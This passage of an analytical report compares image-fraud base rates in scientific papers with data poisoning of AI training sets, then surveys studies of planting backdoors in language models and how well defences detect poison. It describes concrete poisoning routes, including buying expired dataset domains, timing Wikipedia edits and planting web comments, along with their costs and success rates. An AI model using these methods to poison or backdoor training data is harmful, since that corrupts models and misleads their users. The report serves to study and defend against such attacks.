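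Chaturvedi and colleagues compare their 3.9% with the 3.8% from 2016 and conclude that duplication has not become more common, at least in their data. But every paper in the 2016 sample mentioned Western blots, so nearly all of them probably had images to check. The 9.4% is therefore the better figure to compare with the 3.8%.

This difference doesn't show that duplication has more than doubled. ASM's staff had software to help them, and about 5% of their cases involved images from earlier articles, a kind of reuse the 2016 survey did not look for. They also counted some reused control images that authors only had to acknowledge in a caption. And they checked unpublished manuscripts, which nobody had yet had a chance to correct.

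The American Association for Cancer Research had a similar experience when it tried Proofig at nine journals between January 2021 and May 2022. From 2,220 manuscripts that were close to acceptance, editors selected 1,367 with suitable images and sent the authors 207 queries about possible duplicates. Evanko's *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* reports that 12 of these were false alarms. In 58 other cases, the authors said they had repeated the image on purpose for presentation. These numbers give six possible rates.

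| What counts as a problem | Share of 1,367 screened | Share of all 2,220 |
|---|---|---|
| Any query to authors (207) | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| A real duplicate (195) | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| A real duplicate that was not for presentation (137) | 10.0% | 6.2% |

The other surveys have the same ambiguity. David's 115 papers are 16% of those with relevant images but 7.5% of all 1,540 articles. For the depression studies, Nature's *How papers with doctored images can affect scientific reviews* (2024) gave the share as "some 10%" of more than 1,000 papers. That would be consistent with the 19% if only about half of the papers contained images.

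The base rate should come from the same kind of material the detector will examine. If a journal runs software only on manuscripts with images, its base rate is the share of those manuscripts that have problematic images. An editor who used a rate from the wrong survey could badly misjudge how many flagged manuscripts have real problems. The hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 42% at a base rate of 3.9%, and 65% at 9.4%. Its precision would be only 5% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s rate of 0.3%, and 92% at the haemorrhage studies' rate of 40%.

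### Error and intent

None of these figures is a rate of fraud. The comparison with poisoned data depends on the share of cases that were deliberate, which is much harder to measure.

In 2016 Bik and colleagues wrote that at least half of their problem papers had features suggestive of deliberate manipulation. That would be at least 1.9% of all the papers they screened. But "at least half" matches none of their categories. Altered duplicates made up 25% of the problem papers, and altered and repositioned duplicates together made up 71%. They could not determine intent, so "at least half" is best read as an expert judgement about how the images looked.

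A later analysis of the same data, *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, treats the three categories as a scale from likely error to likely intent. For cases in the middle, the evidence of intent depends partly on how often the problem recurs. David accepts that a single overlapping image might be an honest mistake, but shows figures in which one set of tissue photographs overlaps repeatedly.

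Journals can ask authors what happened, and most give innocent explanations. At ASM, the most common were that authors had accidentally left a placeholder image in a figure or had deliberately reused a control in a large experiment. Others had mislabelled folders or made mistakes while assembling a figure. The society revoked six acceptances, or 0.23% of the manuscripts it screened, because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or did not provide the original data. In Evanko's trial, authors described 63% of the duplications as unintentional. In five cases they offered no explanation or were still investigating, and those manuscripts did not go forward. The 2018 study of *Molecular and Cellular Biology* also attributed most duplications to errors in preparing figures, although the journal retracted five of the 59 papers.

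The people who gave these answers had a strong interest in appearing innocent. A forger could keep an acceptance by supplying a plausible replacement image, and an honest researcher could lose one because the original files were gone. The six revoked acceptances therefore show how often authors failed to satisfy the journal, which may differ from how often they cheated.

Reviewers who could judge only the published papers came to harsher conclusions. The 2024 conference abstract on the depression studies attributes most of the problems to conscious efforts to mislead. It adds that the problem papers reported larger effects on average. Someone may have been improving the results, or careless laboratories may produce both duplicated images and exaggerated effects. Aquarius and colleagues thought it unlikely that problems across so many institutions were all innocent, and they say every problem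 paper should be investigated as potential misconduct. Their reasoning supports opening an inquiry, but it does not establish what share of the papers is fraudulent.

Other estimates come from asking researchers directly. In *Image fraud in nuclear medicine research*, 39 of 284 respondents (13.7%) admitted to falsifying images in some way in the previous five years. A much broader analysis of 18 surveys, cited by Bik and colleagues, found that 1.9% of researchers admitted to modifying, falsifying or fabricating data. The gap may be partly because the nuclear medicine survey's definition included choosing unrepresentative images to support a conclusion, which was the form of falsification its respondents reported most often. Surveys that look for duplicated images would not have counted this, because it leaves no duplicate to find. The percentages also refer to people over several years, so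 we cannot convert them into a share of papers without knowing how many papers each person falsified.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Every survey also misses some bad papers. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the true rate $b$ is the measured rate $q$ divided by the recall $r$:

$$b = \frac{q}{r}$$

Finding $r$ is difficult, but a second search gives a rough idea of it. In *Toxicology Reports*, David's search by eye found 74 (64%) of the 115 bad papers he eventually identified. His recall by eye was therefore at most 64%, since there may be others he never found.

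Correcting the 2016 survey for that recall would raise its estimate from 3.8% to 5.9%. But the recall was measured for a different searcher and a different journal, and it also counted reuse across papers, which is very hard to spot by eye. The true correction could therefore be smaller or larger.

Evanko describes a small but more direct comparison. Five editors examined 27 manuscripts by eye and found five duplications in three of them. They then used Proofig, checked its output and found 11 duplications in eight manuscripts.

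A method called capture-recapture goes further and estimates how many cases both searches missed. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. With two searches for bad papers, the estimate is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found, $m$ is the number that both found and $N$ is the estimated total.

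Suppose Ana finds 60 bad papers in a collection and Ben, working separately, finds 80. They have 48 in common. (The example is invented.) Ben found 48 of Ana's 60 papers, or 80%. If he also found 80% of all the bad papers, his 80 finds imply a total of 100:

$$N = \frac{60 \times 80}{48} = 100$$

Between them they found 60 + 80 − 48 = 92 different papers, so the estimate is that both missed eight.

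Besides the 74 and the 41, the calculation for *Toxicology Reports* requires the number of the 74 papers that Imagetwin also flagged. If it flagged all of them, the estimate is 115 and no cases remain undetected. If it flagged half, the estimate is 74 × 78 / 37 = 156, or 22% of the papers with images.

The formula assumes that Ben is as likely to find a paper that Ana missed as one that she found. This is rarely true, because some duplicates are obvious to everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a collection really contains 200 bad papers, of which 100 are easy and 100 are hard. Ana and Ben each find 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. By chance they will have about 64 easy papers and four hard ones in common, so the estimate is

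$$N = \frac{100 \times 100}{68} \approx 147$$

which is 53 too low. Their lists agree well because both consist mostly of easy cases, and the formula takes that agreement as a sign that little is left to find.

Some bad papers can't be detected either by eye or by software. Aquarius and colleagues give the example of a researcher who photographs two separate areas of one tissue sample and presents them as coming from different animals. The photos don't overlap, so there is nothing to match. David mentions images taken from paywalled papers that Imagetwin's library does not include, which a person is also unlikely to recognise. If Ana and Ben's first collection had 50 more papers like these, the true total would rise from 100 to 150, but they would find the same papers as before and their estimate would stay at 100.

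The estimate can also be too high. Software is much better than people at finding reuse across papers, while some of the haemorrhage papers had problems that only a person noticed. If two searches tend to find different kinds of problem, they have few cases in common, and a small $m$ inflates $N$. False alarms on one list also inflate $N$, because the other search is unlikely to repeat them. Investigators can reduce these errors by confirming every case first and making a separate estimate for each kind of duplication, but the estimates will still leave out papers that neither search could have found.

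## How does poison get into training data, and how often has it been found?

Image-fraud researchers disagree about whether the rate is nearer 4% or 40%, but there is no comparable survey of poisoned training data. Researchers have mostly measured exposure, meaning how much of a dataset an attacker could have changed. Only a few have searched for poison that someone actually planted.

### Expired links and well-timed edits

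Most early papers on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that it was practical for an outsider to get chosen material into a web-scale dataset.

In one of their two methods, *split-view poisoning*, an attacker buys expired domains that an image dataset still links to and changes the pictures there. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned image links from 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010. Older datasets were generally more exposed. But COYO-700M had taken almost a year to compile, so on the day it came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. In each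 of the ten datasets, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images.

That matters only if people still download from the links. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered them with an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the links they controlled in a dataset and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

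They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a similar test, they got a safety filter to label a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Six of the datasets have since published cryptographic hashes of their images, which let downloaders reject any image that has changed.

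In the other method, *frontrunning*, an attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before a scheduled snapshot copies it. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a page would be copied to within about half an hour for most articles. In the edit records, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the bad edit. From these findings, they estimated that a single well-timed edit would reach the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

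The researchers made no edits, and their estimate doesn't account for the editing limits and bans that would stop anyone from vandalising Wikipedia on that scale. The 6.5% is best read as the chance that one edit gets through, and is a poor measure of how much of Wikipedia one person could poison.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo models. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues therefore studied a route that could reach ordinary web pages of every kind, which is to post comments on them. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

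$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Each probability applies only to pages that got through the step before.

To estimate the first probability, the study scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comments on 3.4%. The study also replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, so nothing was posted on real websites. It ran these copies through the extraction software used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

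Then came three filters. Basic rules about such things as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so the chance of inclusion is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could manage.

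The 3.4% probably overstates an attacker's access, because it counts all pages with comment sections, and many of those require an account. In a larger set of 372,883 pages with comments, the researchers found only 84,429 forms that accept comments without an account, or about 23%. If an attacker used only those forms, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to around 820,000. But an attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would waste far fewer attempts. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and other dataset builders use different ones.

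The comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page.

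Some model builders also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. This removed most of the crudest poison. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger for unsafe answers survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a faithful rewrite preserves fluent claims even when they are false.

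Graf and colleagues tested advertising as another way to put text on other people's pages, but no advertiser's text made it through extraction. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that fetches the advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the extraction software could not read. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

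### What the planted comments did to models

To test the effect on models, Graf and colleagues wrote questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each pair of companies, they mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The table gives the average score for preferring the favoured company, where 50% means no preference.

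| Model and stage | No poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| The same, after instruction training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| The same, after instruction training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Pretraining on the poison clearly shifted both models. After instruction training on clean data, the larger one scored only two or three points above its unpoisoned counterpart. Clean models of different sizes varied by about that much, so the remaining effect may be partly noise. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and answer, no effect remained in the largest model.

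The amounts were also larger than the percentages make them seem. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the inclusion test. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of being included, an attacker would have to comment on nearly 8 million pages to place that many. Graf and colleagues show that attackers can get text into training data through comments, but their results suggest that lastingly changing a model's opinions would take far more than 250 of them.

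### How many documents are enough?

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Previous studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would imply that larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

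The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and regarded an increase of 50 as visible damage. With 250 documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any model. For the 13-billion-parameter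 model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The largest model learned the behaviour from about as many examples as the smallest, even though it saw more than 20 times as much clean text. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Builders often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so an attacker would need a different way to insert poisoned examples, such as posing as a contractor. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied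 the practicality of this less than that of poisoning web pages.

The 250-document result does not establish a general threshold for poisoning, though it has often been used as one. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data under complicated conditions. Anthropic, which took part in the study, adds that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

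*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples to plant a hidden action. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data. But the results do not support the figure of 250, because no run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data.

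Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could plant a harmful action in models that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through full, clean instruction and reinforcement training. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the trigger was something that occurs in ordinary use, their 4-billion-parameter model produced the planted action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5%. It was 1.4%, in a single training run, with the rare trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, which is still ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

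Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor became stronger in larger models. For the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models lost more of a planted preference. This may be because a preference affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. But this is a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

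### What people have found in real datasets

All of those researchers planted the poison themselves. Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone else had already exploited expired domains. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

The researchers started with CC3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images, because they had the original files. Among domains with more than ten images, only one fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a domain squatter who had bought the lapsed name and returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing cryptographic hashes turned up two more suspect domains, but neither had changed owners, and the owners had only re-saved the images in a different form.

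The researchers had no original files for LAION-400M, only embeddings, so they looked for pictures whose embeddings had changed. By August 2022, 183 million had changed, nearly half the dataset, spread over 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. Because so many pictures change for innocent reasons, a different picture at an old link is very weak evidence of an attack. The search could also have missed pictures altered too subtly to change the embedding, as well as every other kind of poisoning.

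Since then, some people have begun to poison data openly. Artists can use Nightshade, a free program that makes small changes to a picture so that models trained on it learn to associate the wrong image with a word. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 treated images could corrupt a model's response to one prompt. But downloads don't show how many treated pictures are online, or whether any have damaged a commercial model. Other researchers have found that simple processing, such as enlarging the pictures, weakens this kind of protection.

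Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, targets language models. Participating website owners send AI crawlers to faulty text and code. The project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples of its output. Three people checked 322 of them by hand and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming tools in 68%.

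Zhang and colleagues then searched Common Crawl for material from Poison Fountain and from *tarpits*, programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. They found eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as running such tools, and downloaded every page that Common Crawl had stored from them between January and June 2026. The pages from three of the addresses included 564 distinct documents of tool output, of which 14 came from Poison Fountain, 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes and 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built. They also found one Nepenthes page from early 2025 in FineWeb, a filtered public dataset for pretraining.

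The 14 Poison Fountain documents are the clearest case of real poison in a public source of training data. The project had announced its purpose, and the researchers checked the stored pages themselves. But they searched only three known addresses, all run by the people who had developed the tools. The search gives a minimum count but no base rate, and someone who wanted to plant a backdoor would be unlikely to announce the address on Reddit.

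Other incidents are harder to classify because many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat a false claim without having trained on it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. The network publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that it was writing for AI systems. But some chatbots cited the network's articles, which suggests they found them by searching. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5% of answers, and attributed them mainly to a lack of other sources on the topic.

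The same doubt applies to an incident described in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members of a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. The group intended to deceive AI systems, but a search summary draws on current web pages, so the incident isn't evidence that anyone poisoned a training set.

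Accidental errors in training data can also look like poisoning. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues in Australia traced it partly to a scan of a 1950s article, in which software had joined words from neighbouring columns. A translation error from Persian, where the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look very similar, probably spread it further. Several language models completed passages with the phrase, probably because they had learned it from their training data, as a poisoner would intend with planted text. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source.

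| Case | Did someone intend to mislead a model? | Is it in training data? | Did it change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes | 14 documents in Common Crawl | Not shown |
| Nepenthes | Mainly meant to waste crawlers' time | One page in FineWeb | Not shown |
| Nightshade | Yes | Not shown | Only in experiments |
| Pravda network | Suspected | Not shown | Chatbots repeated its claims, probably after searching |
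| False report of Trump's death | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | No | Probably | Probably |

Only Poison Fountain clearly counts as poisoning, which requires someone to plant data intentionally but doesn't require the attack to succeed. None of these cases involves both data deliberately planted in training data and a demonstrated effect on a released model.

### Why a random sample cannot supply the base rate

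Image-fraud researchers could estimate a base rate by sampling because papers with problematic images are fairly common. At a rate of 3.8%, a random sample of 80 papers has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The poison that matters in a training set could be a million times rarer.

Suppose a share $p$ of a dataset is poisoned, and a reviewer who never makes a mistake checks $n$ random items. The chance that all of them are clean is

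$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If the reviewer finds no poison, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out 250 poisoned documents in a billion, or one in 4 million, takes about 12 million checks. At ten seconds each, that is almost 17 years of full-time work. Ruling out 250 among the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo web pool would take 116 million checks. If a sample of 20,621 documents, the number of papers in the 2016 image survey, contained no poison, there could still be up to about 145,000 poisoned documents in a billion.

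By the same bound, the search of LAION-400M could establish little. If the researchers had checked 3,000 random domains out of the 4.2 million with changed pictures and found none malicious, as many as 4,200 could still have been.

If reviewers recognise only a share $r$ of the poison they see, the bound becomes $3/(rn)$, so a recall of 50% doubles the number of checks needed to 24 million. Nobody knows $r$ for text that looks ordinary, and without it the sample gives no bound. False alarms would also outnumber real finds. If reviewers wrongly suspect one clean document in 100,000, 12 million checks would produce about 120 false alarms, compared with about three poisoned documents at the rate they are trying to rule out.

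Checking only the places where poison is likely would reduce the work. If 3.4% of a billion pages have comments, and all 250 poisoned documents are among them, about 408,000 error-free checks would be enough. At ten seconds each, that is a little over 1,100 hours of work, which a small team could manage. But the result would apply only to pages with comments, and an attacker could have used an expired domain or a new website instead.

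## How well do current defences detect poisoned data?

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare poison because nearly every sampled document is clean. A detector can instead score every item in the dataset. Each detector relies on some difference between poisoned and clean items, so it works only as long as the attacker cannot avoid that difference.

### Spectral signatures

An attacker can put the same small mark on pictures of many different things and label them all "dog". A model trained on these pictures learns that the mark means "dog". *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that the marked pictures share a feature that real dog pictures lack, so the model's embeddings of them shift in the same direction. The spectral signatures method can detect the attack by looking for that direction among all the items with one label.

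1. **Centre the embeddings.** Calculate the average embedding $\bar{h}$ and subtract it from each item's embedding $h_i$.
2. **Find the main direction of variation.** This is the direction $v$, of length 1, along which the centred embeddings are most spread out.
3. **Score each item** by its squared projection onto that direction:

$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar{h})\big)^2$$

4. **Remove the items with the highest scores** and train a new model on the rest.

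The score is squared because the poisoned items may lie at either end of the line. In the invented example below, each embedding has only two numbers, and items G and H are poisoned.

| Item | Embedding | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| E | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| F | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
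| G | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 9 |
| H | (4, −1) | (3, −1) | 9 |

The average is (1, 0). After subtracting it, the squared values add up to 26 horizontally and 12 vertically, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the main direction is horizontal. G and H get the highest scores. A cautious defender who removed three items would also lose D, which is clean but unusual.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reported this pattern in its experiments. Adding marked images to a class clearly increased the class's variation along its main directions, and the marked images' scores separated from the clean images' scores.

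The method needs the poison to be a noticeable share of the items it examines. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is shifted by a distance $\delta$, the variance in that direction grows by

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

Let $\delta$ be 10 times the ordinary standard deviation. If 5% of the items are poisoned, they add 4.75 times the ordinary variance, which is easy to detect. If 250 in a billion are poisoned, they add only 0.000025 times the ordinary variance. The main direction would then reflect something harmless, such as the difference between two topics, so the method would remove unusual clean documents.

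Labels help because poisoned examples aimed at the class "dog" make up a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. Web text has no such labels. The defender also needs a model that has already learned the trigger, which for pretraining could mean training once to find the poison and again without it. SPECTRE, a later method, estimates ordinary variation more carefully so that a weaker signal stands out. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes it as very effective at low poisoning rates, but also as computationally demanding on very large datasets and liable to miss subtle attacks.

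### Clusters, outliers and suspicious text

Activation clustering also works on one class at a time. It takes each item's values from the layer just before the model's output and uses them to sort the items into two groups with k-means. The algorithm puts each item with the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The defender then removes the smaller group.

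Gupta and Passerone report F1 scores near 100% for this method on backdoors in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method relies on the poisoned items forming a separate minority. But k-means produces two groups even if nothing is poisoned. It might split a clean class of dogs into indoor and outdoor pictures, and a defender who didn't check how distinct the groups were would throw one of them away.

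Anomaly filters look for isolated items instead. One, deep k-NN, measures how far each item's embedding is from its nearest neighbours and removes the most distant items. This can catch a picture that doesn't resemble the rest of its class. It would be less useful against 250 nearly identical documents, since each would have 249 close neighbours. Deduplication might catch those documents.

Tests by Graf and colleagues suggest that quality filters, which were not designed to find poison, detect it poorly. The filters removed almost all the pages with planted comments, but they also removed almost all the pages with their original comments, so the planted pages' share of the surviving data fell by only about a quarter.

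A language-model judge reads each item and decides whether it is suitable for training. It can recognise an explicit instruction to misbehave, but it cannot detect an attack in which no single item has anything wrong with it. In a *clean-label* attack, for example, every item has a correct label, and the harm comes from what the items teach together. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors.

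### Training many models and taking a vote

Another approach limits the damage without finding the poison. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi described one version, deep partition aggregation, in 2020. The builder divides the training data into many parts, using a hash of each item to assign it to a part, then trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote on every answer. The hash depends only on the item itself, so a planted item ends up in one part and can change at most one vote.

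This provides a guarantee. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each corrupted model can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Planting $m$ items therefore cannot change the answer if

$$2m < n_1 - n_2$$

If the answer wins by 700 votes to 200, planting up to 249 items cannot change it, whatever they contain. This limit is the answer's *certificate*. Altering an existing item can count as two changes, because the old version is removed from one part and the new version may be added to another.

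To withstand 250 planted documents, the leading answer must be ahead by at least 501 votes, so the builder needs at least 501 models. If the builder divided the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo web pool into 501 parts, one for each model, each model would see about 19 million documents. Training all of them might take no more computation than training one model of the same size on everything, but each would know far less. Every answer would also require running all 501 models, and correct answers that depend on facts found in only a few parts would tend to be outvoted.

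The guarantees are modest even on small images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Levine and Feizi could guarantee for at least half of the test images that planting up to nine training images would not change the answer. An ensemble of language models would have to vote on each token, because they write one token at a time, and the guarantee for a whole answer would be only as strong as its closest vote.

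### Poison that looks like ordinary homework

Filters do not need hundreds of models, so builders are more likely to use them. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested several filters on poison in a fine-tuning dataset of the kind that companies collect from the public. The poison made a model more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed. In one model, 50 poisoned examples let an attacker recover 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. The poisoned examples were about ordinary mathematics problems and contained nothing garbled or offensive.

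For the filtering test, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. They used three anomaly detectors, called CVDD, DATE and SIK, and applied each to the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together. They also had a language model judge each complete example. They compared the ten resulting configurations by F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

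$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0.038 |
| Language-model judge | Both | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
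| The other five configurations | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Exactly half of the configurations in Furukawa and Oprea's results detected no poisoned examples, although they write that most detected none. The best configuration missed most of the poisoned examples. In the data, 2% of examples were poisoned, and the judge's precision was slightly below that, so choosing examples at random would have worked about as well.

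DATE's recall of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because DATE probably found two of only five distinct poisoned instructions. The poisoned instructions followed a template, and the researchers removed duplicate texts before the test, so few distinct ones probably remained. DATE flagged 2% of the remaining texts, or about 100, and 2% of those, or about two, were poisoned.

The researchers also helped the anomaly detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the texts, because they knew that about 2% of the examples were poisoned. A real builder would not know that figure.

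Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Phantom Transfer*, where a different fine-tuning attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Looking at relationships between items

If each poisoned item can look normal, a detector may do better by comparing items. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a filter for image-text datasets that works this way. They argue that an attacker can disguise individual items, but the items must still push the model towards the same behaviour, which can leave patterns across the dataset.

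TraceGuard calculates six measures for each item using existing image and text models, so nobody has to train on the suspect data first. One measure asks whether pictures that look alike have similar captions. If $t_i$ is the embedding of an item's text and $N(i)$ is the set of ten items with the most similar pictures, the measure is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \cos(t_i, t_j)$$

where the cosine is close to 1 for similar texts. A low value means that the text does not fit the picture's neighbours. Other measures record how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better. TraceGuard ranks every item on these measures and looks for items near the top of several rankings. It then refines the selection, for example by adding items that share an uncommon phrase with it, and decides for itself how much to remove.

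Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned items and 5.4% of the clean ones. VDC, the competing filter with the best recall, removed 46.9% of the poisoned items and 23.0% of the clean ones. Models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard scored 1% or less on the attack's success measure in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

High recall did not always stop the attack, because the poison that was missed could be enough to sustain it. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, Li and colleagues removed only the poison TraceGuard had found, and the attack still worked 79.0% of the time. When they removed all of the poison, the rate fell to 1.6%.

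### Harder to detect, easier to repair

Attackers can try to avoid detection by planting less poisoned data, but this may weaken the attack. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured this trade-off in image classifiers. An attack is *robust* if it still works after the defender tries to repair the model, such as by training it further on a small set of trusted pictures. It is *detectable* if a test can distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one.

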